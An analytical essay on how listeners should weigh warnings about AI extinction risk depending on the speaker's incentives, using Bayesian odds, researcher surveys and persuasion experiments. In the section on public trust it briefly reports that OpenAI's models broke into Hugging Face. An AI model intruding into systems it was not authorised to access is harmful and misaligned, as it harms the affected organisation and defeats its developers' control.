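Telling an AI executive who warns about AI, "If you believed that, you would stop building it," is like a child telling a parent who warns against smoking, "But you smoke." The objection raises a fair question about the executive's sincerity, and Dario Amodei has an answer to it, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of bias when he says it spreads fear to shape regulation. That accusation can discredit the company's word but not its arguments. Complaints about Sacks's own investments can likewise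 discredit his word but not his arguments.

### A published argument and a report from inside

In November 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, a paper about AI systems that design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. He argues that people do not even have a clear framework for predicting how this would turn out. He also uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to analyse whether one party should start the process when another faces the same decision.

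A made-up example shows how a reader can check reasoning of this kind. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to start. The first to start creates a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would hit both, and the second adds only 2 percentage points. Each thinks the prize is worth 2 extra points of risk but not 10. A company that expects its rival to wait will wait too, and one that expects its rival to start will start. Two companies that trusted each other could therefore both hold back, while two that did not would both go ahead, which each considers a worse result. A reader might dispute the numbers, or object that real companies can watch each other and sign agreements. Neither objection depends on who made the argument, and Conitzer's reasoning would be just as good or bad if he owned shares in an AI company or took money from donors who fear AI.

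In the resignation thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Jacob Coxon makes a different sort of claim, that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. An outsider cannot test this by reasoning alone. Its value depends on whether Coxon was present for the private conversations, whether he remembers them accurately and whether he had a reason to embellish them. His career and motives are therefore relevant, as is the fact that senior colleagues backed him up.

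It can still matter who makes an argument. A reader who cannot follow the game theory has to trust someone else's judgement that it is sound. Some premises also depend on facts that only insiders know, such as how close a company is to automating its own research. And an author with an interest in the conclusion can present sound arguments for one side and omit those for the other, as a barrister does in court. A reader who knows about that interest has a reason to look for the omitted arguments.

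### How far a warning should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent, for example, means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The probabilities in the example below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

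Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious risk. An executive whose company would profit from alarm then issues a warning. The listener puts the probability of such a warning at 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the listener's original odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, so the warning raises the listener's estimate only slightly, from 10 to about 14 per cent.

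Now suppose the warning comes from an employee who will lose a lot of money and probably her career by giving it. Few people would make that sacrifice, so the listener puts the probability of her warning at 0.3 if the risk is serious and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 6, the new odds are 6 to 9, and the listener's belief rises to 40 per cent. Her warning is stronger evidence than the executive's, even though she was less likely to speak up, because she would so rarely have given it without a serious risk.

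The result depends on how much the employee actually gave up by issuing the warning. If she is already rich and has another job waiting, even a mild worry might be enough to make her speak. If a warning brings fame, some people will issue one partly for the attention. The table gives plausible figures for these cases and for people who say nothing.

| What the listener observes | Probability if the risk is serious | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
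|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that suits the speaker | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| A warning that costs the speaker a lot | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |
| A warning that costs the speaker little | 0.4 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 23% |
| A costly warning that also brings fame | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 16% |
| Silence from someone whom a warning would suit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Silence from someone whom a warning would cost a lot | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 8% |

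The executive's silence would have been more informative than his warning. If a company that profits from alarm stops raising it, listeners should wonder whether the company has learned there is less to fear. An employee's silence is much less informative, because most people in her position would keep quiet whatever they believed, and even less so if she has signed a secret exit agreement.

### What insiders know, and who becomes one

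The rise to 40 per cent depends on people like the speaker being more likely to believe the warning when the danger is real. A large sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker believes the warning, but it is evidence of danger only if that condition holds.

In a hypothetical group of employees strongly inclined to fear AI, 60 per cent would believe the risk was serious if it were, and 40 per cent would believe so even if it were not. Their belief therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. A sacrifice cannot raise that ratio, because it only confirms that they hold the belief. A listener who initially put the probability of serious risk at 10 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent, the same as for the executive whose warning was good for business.

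Safety teams probably attract people who were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and could not show whether their views led them to the job or the job changed their views. Still, given so wide a gap, it is unsurprising that a safety researcher considers AI dangerous.

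Insiders do have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, failed tests and internal forecasts months before anyone else. This makes their beliefs more responsive to the facts, particularly about how quickly models are improving. Worried people outside the companies can also forecast progress well. Epoch AI looked back at predictions about AI progress in 2025 by a group it described as junior AI professionals. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at everything would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks of AI research ability.

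People who have predicted benchmark scores well deserve some trust about next year's scores. To estimate the chance of extinction, they would also have to predict how governments, rival companies and AI systems that do not yet exist will behave, and nobody has a record on that. Insiders' estimates range from Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" to the 70 per cent that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave for the next three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which collects these figures, notes that they rest on different assumptions. Those assumptions could account for some of the gap, but if people could learn the answer by working at a frontier company, those who had done so would probably agree more closely. An employee therefore has much less authority on whether humanity will survive than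 on whether her company skipped a safety test.

### Leavers and their colleagues

Public resignations add another selection effect. Suppose each of a company's 5,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm over the next few years if the risk is small, and a 1 in 100 chance if it is serious. On average, about 5 would resign in the first case and about 50 in the second. The chance of at least one resignation is above 99 per cent either way, so the news that someone has resigned in alarm is almost no evidence of how serious the risk is. The number of resignations would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely know it.

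The figures of 0.3 and 0.05 in the earlier example applied to one employee, chosen before she had said anything. Reporters instead look for whoever has resigned. A listener who treats a famous former employee as if she had been chosen at random will therefore give her warning too much weight.

If two employees each gave a warning at personal sacrifice, with a likelihood ratio of 6, and neither had influenced the other, the listener could multiply the ratios to get 36. Odds of 1 to 9 would become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. But if the second employee was only trusting the first, the listener should stay at 40 per cent, the probability after the first warning alone.

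Treating opinions as independent when they aren't gives absurd results for large groups. If each person's opinion has a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, which is very weak evidence, a hundred independent opinions turn odds of 1 to 9 into more than 1,500 to 1. One count of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* was 1,171, but the signatories came from a handful of companies, and many of them read the same papers, talked to the same colleagues and knew who else had signed. Their signatures therefore amount to far fewer than 1,171 separate pieces of evidence about AI, though the statement is good evidence that its concerns are widespread at those companies.

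A survey of AI models is an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI was to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than human researchers give. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written and are unlikely to be independent judgements. Asking all 241 models therefore provides little more evidence about the risk than asking ten.

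People are less alike than language models, and some pairs of human witnesses provide much stronger evidence than others. If a safety researcher and her manager came to the field through the same fellowship and live in the same city, their agreement adds little to what either says alone. It would be much stronger evidence if the researcher agreed with an engineer who had joined to build better models and had thought the safety team was exaggerating until he saw the test results.

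### How staying can bend judgement

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. About three months after leaving, he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), on what he thought the company had done to his judgement. He says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

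Zarkesh says Anthropic justifies building the most powerful models on the grounds that it does not trust anyone else to lead the race. This gives it an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the better it thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration. Zarkesh believes individuals feel the same pressure. People who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful, and they have trouble noticing a bias that all their intelligent and well-meaning colleagues share. Although he had doubts while he worked there, he wrote that "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, adds that he used to describe the company's culture as a "hive mind".

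Part of what Zarkesh says is an argument that would hold even if he had never worked at Anthropic. Any organisation that justifies a dangerous activity by its rivals' bad character has a reason to go on believing in that bad character. Other parts are testimony. Only insiders can confirm his impression that Anthropic set a very high bar for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind. His claim that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions falls between the two, because anyone can check it against the published versions of the company's policy.

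Leaving can also bias judgement, because someone who has given up a job at Anthropic has a reason to conclude that he was right to go. Zarkesh reports that hundreds of conversations since then have strengthened the doubts that led him to leave. He spoke with people at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, many of whom could be expected to have reservations about Anthropic. But he also praises Amodei's motives and credits the company with real sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run. A writer who only wanted to justify himself could have left these points out.

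The bias he describes could sway Anthropic's staff in either direction. They have a reason to understate the harm done by their own work, but they also have a reason to overstate the danger of AI in general, because the company's case for existing depends on AI being very dangerous in careless hands. Yoshua Bengio described only the first of these reasons when he admitted that he once played down the risk because of what it implied about his life's work.

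### Four speakers

A serving head of safety who warns about extinction takes some risk, but how much depends on the employer. Anthropic's founders have said similar things for years, so Hubinger's warning was probably less risky for him than it would have been for someone at a company whose leaders mock such fears. He also leads the kind of team that worried people join. For both reasons, his estimate of more than 10 per cent, which CBS News put in its headline (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026), should move a listener only slightly. His admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence deserves much more weight, because it embarrasses his employer.

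A capabilities researcher who quits is a better witness in two respects. He did not take a job that consists of worrying about AI, and he gives up pay and a career that most people in his field want. Coxon also gave up unvested shares. But his post made him famous, and while he could hardly have counted on that, the next person to resign will know it is possible. Coxon is also one of thousands of researchers who could have quit. His warning deserves more weight than a typical executive's, but less than the 40 per cent example would suggest.

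A chief executive gives up very little by asking for regulation in general terms. After Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, asked whether this was a safety measure or a "strategic retreat". As testimony about the danger, such a call is close to the first row of the table. Asking for rules that would bind every company means giving up more, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours such rules.

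The details of a proposed rule can still favour the company that proposes it. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text. Companies could use these figures to agree on a pace of development. Zarkesh calls publishing them an act of good faith, since companies normally guard such figures. He also points out that OpenAI may think a limit based on them would suit it better than its rivals. A listener can accept both points and judge the proposal on its merits, by asking whether text prediction is a good measure of danger. Zarkesh thinks it is only a very rough one.

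An investor in AI would probably say the risk is small whether or not it is. If a listener thinks the investor would say so with probability 0.95 when the risk is small and 0.9 when it is serious, hearing it lowers a 10 per cent belief that the risk is serious only to 9.5 per cent. Reassurance from someone who earns a living by warning about AI would be much stronger evidence. If the listener thought the head of a safety charity would say the risk was small with probability 0.3 when it was small and 0.05 when it was serious, the same belief would fall to about 2 per cent.

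Marc Andreessen's investments don't help decide whether his arguments about AI risk are right. He claims that fear of murderous AI is a category error because software isn't alive and so has no motive to harm anyone. Critics reply that a system can pursue a goal without being alive or wanting anything, as a chess program pursues checkmate, and can cause harm in the process.

### What researchers outside the companies think

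Most AI researchers do not work at frontier companies, so their views can be used to check whether the fear is limited to people with a stake in those companies. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. The group invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk reports that 1,321 people answered. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, estimates ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The question set no deadline and covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so headlines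 announcing a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity misstated the researchers' estimate.

Small changes in wording made a large difference to the answers. When the team asked other participants how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median doubled to 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, and participants were evidently giving rough impressions. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, depending on the question.

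Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* he complained that many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. For some, respondents had to assume that someone would build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

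Dietterich's objection applies to only some of the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, cites the finding that 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That figure depends on the assumption he rejects, as the paper acknowledges. The question with a median answer of 5 per cent does not rely on that assumption, so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could have answered zero.

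He also objected more broadly that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis and did not have to defend their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, said the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it was important to know whether AI researchers were worried about extinction and that at least one survey should ask them. Her reply is a good defence of the survey as a measure of opinion, but the median is still not a measurement of the risk.

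Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism. Under Walton's rules, this funding is a fair reason to examine the survey closely, which anyone can do because the questions and answers are public. The odd result about losing control is much better evidence of a problem with the survey than AI Impacts' funding is.

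Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that those who reply to such surveys are disproportionately junior people and people keen to be heard, and she noted that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It adapted the question for the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most.

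In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked an open question instead of asking for probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses, more than three quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, or at most about 10 per cent if answers about alignment, superintelligence and disempowerment are included. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

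The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. The two surveys are compatible, though, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may well be more worried by misinformation, which is already happening. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, about half that of the AI Impacts survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who chose to reply may not be typical. They too have a point of view, since they had already criticised the AI safety field for prioritising speculative risks. They don't claim to predict anything. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that the answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' current perceptions.

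In their survey, respondents who worked at companies were more likely than the others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Most of the companies in the sample were not frontier companies, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that working in the industry makes people alarmist.

Researchers' agreement also depends on how strong the statement is. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Field suggests that better explanations might change their minds, but people also tend to stop reading about a subject they find unconvincing.

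All three surveys are old by the standards of the field, and their respondents had not seen models that can do days of skilled work unaided. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That is a much stronger position than worrying about the future, and far more people hold it than would name extinction as their greatest fear. Researchers can hold it without expecting extinction, since cyberattacks or mass unemployment could be reason enough.

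## How audiences respond to interested sources

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how the source of a message affects people's response to it, usually by giving several groups the same message and changing only the named source. These experiments measure what persuades people, which may have little to do with what ought to persuade them, since few listeners weigh a warning by estimating likelihood ratios.

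### Trusted and distrusted names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment, which took place in a Yale history class. Students received a booklet of four short articles on topics such as a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either version could end with the name of a trusted or a distrusted source. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94 per cent of students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1 per cent had called *Pravda* trustworthy.

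The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions. A net 23 per cent of readers shifted towards the article's conclusion when it carried a trusted name, compared with a net 6.6 per cent when it carried an untrusted one. Both groups did equally well on a quiz about the facts, so the students had learned what *Pravda* supposedly wrote but were less likely to accept it.

Four weeks later the students unexpectedly had to answer the same questions again. The net shift had fallen by about half for the trusted sources, to about 12 per cent, and had risen for the distrusted ones, to about 14 per cent. Psychologists call the delayed gain a "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss thought that people still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its author unless reminded.

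The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran an experiment seven times, with a total of 656 people, and never found it. They did find that trusted sources lost influence over time, at least when people were not prepared to argue back. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín concluded that the effect does occur under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it. The evidence is therefore stronger that trusted sources lose influence over time than that distrusted sources gain it.

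If AI warnings follow the same pattern, the effect of an attack on a speaker's motives, or of an impressive job title, may last only a few weeks. But Hovland and Weiss chose sources who could plausibly have taken either side. They expected no sleeper effect when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that people think of the two together. People who follow AI probably associate Geoffrey Hinton with his warnings in this way. A researcher who was famous for one week is easier to forget.

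The speaker's identity also matters less to people who are paying attention. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message from a likeable or an unlikeable author who gave either two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the author's likeability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss something else were persuaded more by the likeable author. The study tested likeability rather than disinterest, but the result suggests that someone scrolling past a resignation post will rely more on who wrote it than a legislator who has to draft a bill will.

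### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people a newspaper interview with a convicted criminal who argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Other participants read the same statements from a respected public official. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts. *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter from Rozenberg Quarterly, cites the study to explain why people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

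Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken investigated the reason in 1978. Wood described the experiment in her master's thesis (Wood, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, 1978). Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of a strict clean-up. Some participants learned that he used to work with environmental groups, others that he used to work with industry. Some learned that he was addressing environmentalists and tourism businesses, others that he was addressing the company's workers.

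The lawyer's background and audience gave people two reasons to doubt him. If he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts, which the psychologists called a knowledge bias. If he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, people thought he might not mean it, which is called a reporting bias. Either suspicion made him less persuasive. When his position went against his background or his audience's views, people could not explain it by his circumstances, so they thought it more likely that the facts supported him.

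The same distinction applies to people who warn about AI. A safety researcher who has always feared the technology may be suspected of knowledge bias, and an executive talking to investors may be suspected of reporting bias. The distinction also explains how two listeners can react in opposite ways to the same speaker. Someone who expects companies to play down their products' dangers will be surprised, and perhaps convinced, when Sam Altman talks about extinction, while someone who believes David Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering will hear what they expected.

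The effect is less reliable than the famous studies suggest. Wood tried to reproduce it with 288 female undergraduates, who read interviews with a fictional student called Jim. He supported or opposed unlimited free speech, then took a position on restricting pornography that either matched or clashed with that view. Readers considered him less biased when his positions clashed. But the difference in how far readers changed their own opinions fell just short of statistical significance, and the thesis is inconsistent about its direction. According to the discussion, Jim persuaded more people when his position was unexpected, but according to a sentence in the results, he persuaded fewer. Wood also cites an earlier study in which a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one whose background the audience did not know.

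Readers in her experiment remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them. They apparently felt less need to examine what he said once they had decided he was unbiased. That is reasonable on a subject people care little about, but risky on one that matters. A statement can be good evidence when the speaker gives something up by making it, as the previous section explained. But the people in these experiments were responding to surprise, and a speaker can surprise an audience without giving anything up or knowing much.

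### When an adviser discloses a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest is supposed to help listeners by telling them when to be sceptical. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from such conflicts includes disclosure. An experiment with jars of coins, published in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), gave the first strong reason to doubt that disclosure works. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the details.

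The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed how much money was in each of six jars after seeing it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and handed one to each estimator.

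Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. In one group, the advisers' pay also depended on the accuracy of the estimator's guess. In the other two groups, advisers earned more, up to $5.50, the further the estimator guessed above the true value. The experimenters did not mention this conflict to estimators in one of these groups. In the other, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. Advisers also recorded their own honest estimates, with a bonus for accuracy, so the experimenters could measure how much each one exaggerated.

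The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the average results.

| | Adviser's private estimate | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess | Size of estimator's error | Estimator's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

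Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions by about $3 over what they privately believed when the conflict was undisclosed, and by about $7 when the estimator knew about it. Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

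Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, but not enough. It raised the average suggestion by $4.00, and estimators discounted suggestions by only $2.67 more, so their guesses still rose by $1.33. Advisers earned more when their conflict was disclosed, and estimators earned less.

Parts of this result are weak. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the increase in their scepticism missed it by more. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the truth. The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right by luck. But individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error grew by $1.55, which was a statistically significant increase.

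A second experiment in the dissertation addressed some of these problems. Its 261 participants assessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which they could judge fairly well, and each adviser stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds. Advisers had to write the disclosure out by hand. They suggested an average of about $204,000 without a conflict of interest, $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate, but disclosure still affected earnings much as it had in the jar experiment.

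Cain also reports a test, run with Don Moore, of whether people can ignore a number once they have heard it. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after suggesting an answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. Their answers still followed the suggested numbers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Someone who hears that AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction may also find the figure hard to ignore, even after learning that the speaker raises money by warning about extinction. The same may be true of a figure close to zero from an investor.

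Later studies have qualified the finding. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), people corrected for biased advice much better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make bias worse but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict often avoided one if they would have to disclose it.

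Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest helps listeners. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. They had in mind doctors, who are more often biased without knowing it. The same is probably true of most people who talk about AI risk, and a listener cannot easily correct for a bias that the speaker sincerely denies.

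Public debate about AI differs from the experiment in ways that could make biased advice either less or more of a problem. An anonymous student lost nothing by inflating a number, whereas rivals and journalists check a well-known researcher's statements. But the students eventually learned what was in the jars, and even that did not visibly help them, while nobody can look up the true chance of extinction. The experiments are a poor argument for secrecy, because a listener who does not know about a conflict has no reason to seek a second opinion. They suggest that the disclosures evaluators and newspapers publish are more useful alongside the judgement of someone without the conflict.

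### Whom the public trusts on AI

Americans have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, according to a survey study by Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus* (summarised in *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general*, 2025). The main complaint was a lack of prudence, as people thought that AI research was having unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists depended less on politics than views of the other two groups did.

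This low rating could make a warning more or less credible. A researcher who calls her own field reckless confirms what many people already suspect. But people who consider AI scientists imprudent may also hesitate to rely on their judgement of the danger.

Many Americans also distrust companies and officials on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that respondents most trusted university researchers and the military to develop AI, with about half expressing confidence in each, and least trusted Facebook.

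These questions are about whom people would trust to build or regulate AI, not whom they would believe about its dangers. Someone who doesn't trust Anthropic with a powerful model might, for that reason, believe its employees when they say the model is dangerous. Pollsters have rarely asked about former employees.

No published poll appears to have tracked trust in these speakers before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026. This would require asking comparable samples the same question both times. Even then, a change in opinion could have come from OpenAI's cancelled model or the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, which were widely reported that month.

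In August 2026 the research firm Engagious (2026) ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to record their reactions while a message plays. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and it had a sizeable persuasive effect.

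The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of the source because the content changed too. The first script relied on three men's word that a danger existed, while the second described something that had happened. News about the break-in was also spreading between the two rounds. Still, people divided politically over the executives, which suggests that the relatively unpolitical view of AI scientists found in the *PNAS Nexus* study does not extend to the heads of AI companies.

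### Whether warnings from famous people mobilise the public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, doubt that warnings of extinction have achieved much, even when eminent people sign them. Their main example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. World-famous people signed it and the press covered it heavily, but Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. In polls, the share of people worried about losing control of AI held steady at around 60 per cent.

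The paper suggests that warnings about existential risk mobilise people poorly because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise, while messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper therefore advises campaigners to talk about familiar harms.

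The message test compared themes, not speakers, so it cannot show that authority figures are ineffective. Search data are also a crude measure of the statement's effect, because it may have reached officials and journalists without prompting any Google searches. Nobody knows how worried the public would have been without it. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation, which gives them a reason to care about what works but no obvious reason to prefer one theme over another.

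Events since then support part of the argument. The voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 were probably thinking more about electricity bills and jobs than about extinction. But Coxon's post about extinction reached a huge audience and drew quick responses from senators. The paper predicts that such attention will not turn into lasting pressure, and three months is too short to test that prediction.

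Other studies have found that people do change their minds after hearing about catastrophe. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent more supportive of federal regulation. These changes were self-reported, however, and people who have just read something alarming may give the answer they think the researcher wants.

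The Harvard event on existential risk had a larger effect on a more unusual audience. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 per cent during a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their views most. They may have learned something, or they may have been less able to resist a persuasive speaker.

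These results do not contradict Trippenbach and his colleagues, because a lecture can convince someone that AI might end humanity without leading them to raise it with a politician. The results also don't show how much of the effect came from the speaker, since everyone in the hall heard the same one.

### An experiment that changes only the speaker

Most experiments on AI risk vary what people read without independently varying the author. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read Stuart Russell, Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner or a *WIRED* article, but these differed in content as well as in author. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested the effect of wording by comparing briefings that described AI systems in human terms with briefings that did not. It also included a "Doomsday" set of articles about severe risks to society.

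An experiment in China comes closest to isolating the effect of the speaker. In April 2026, 635 adults from an online panel received information about AI risks from one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the raw data, including measures of fear, the information's perceived credibility, and trust in AI and in science before and after. The experiment also varied whether the risk was visible or invisible, which left only about 53 people in each of its twelve groups. Pooling the two kinds of risk gives about 106 people per source, enough to detect fairly large differences between sources but not small ones. The six sources did not include former employees or anyone who had lost money by speaking.

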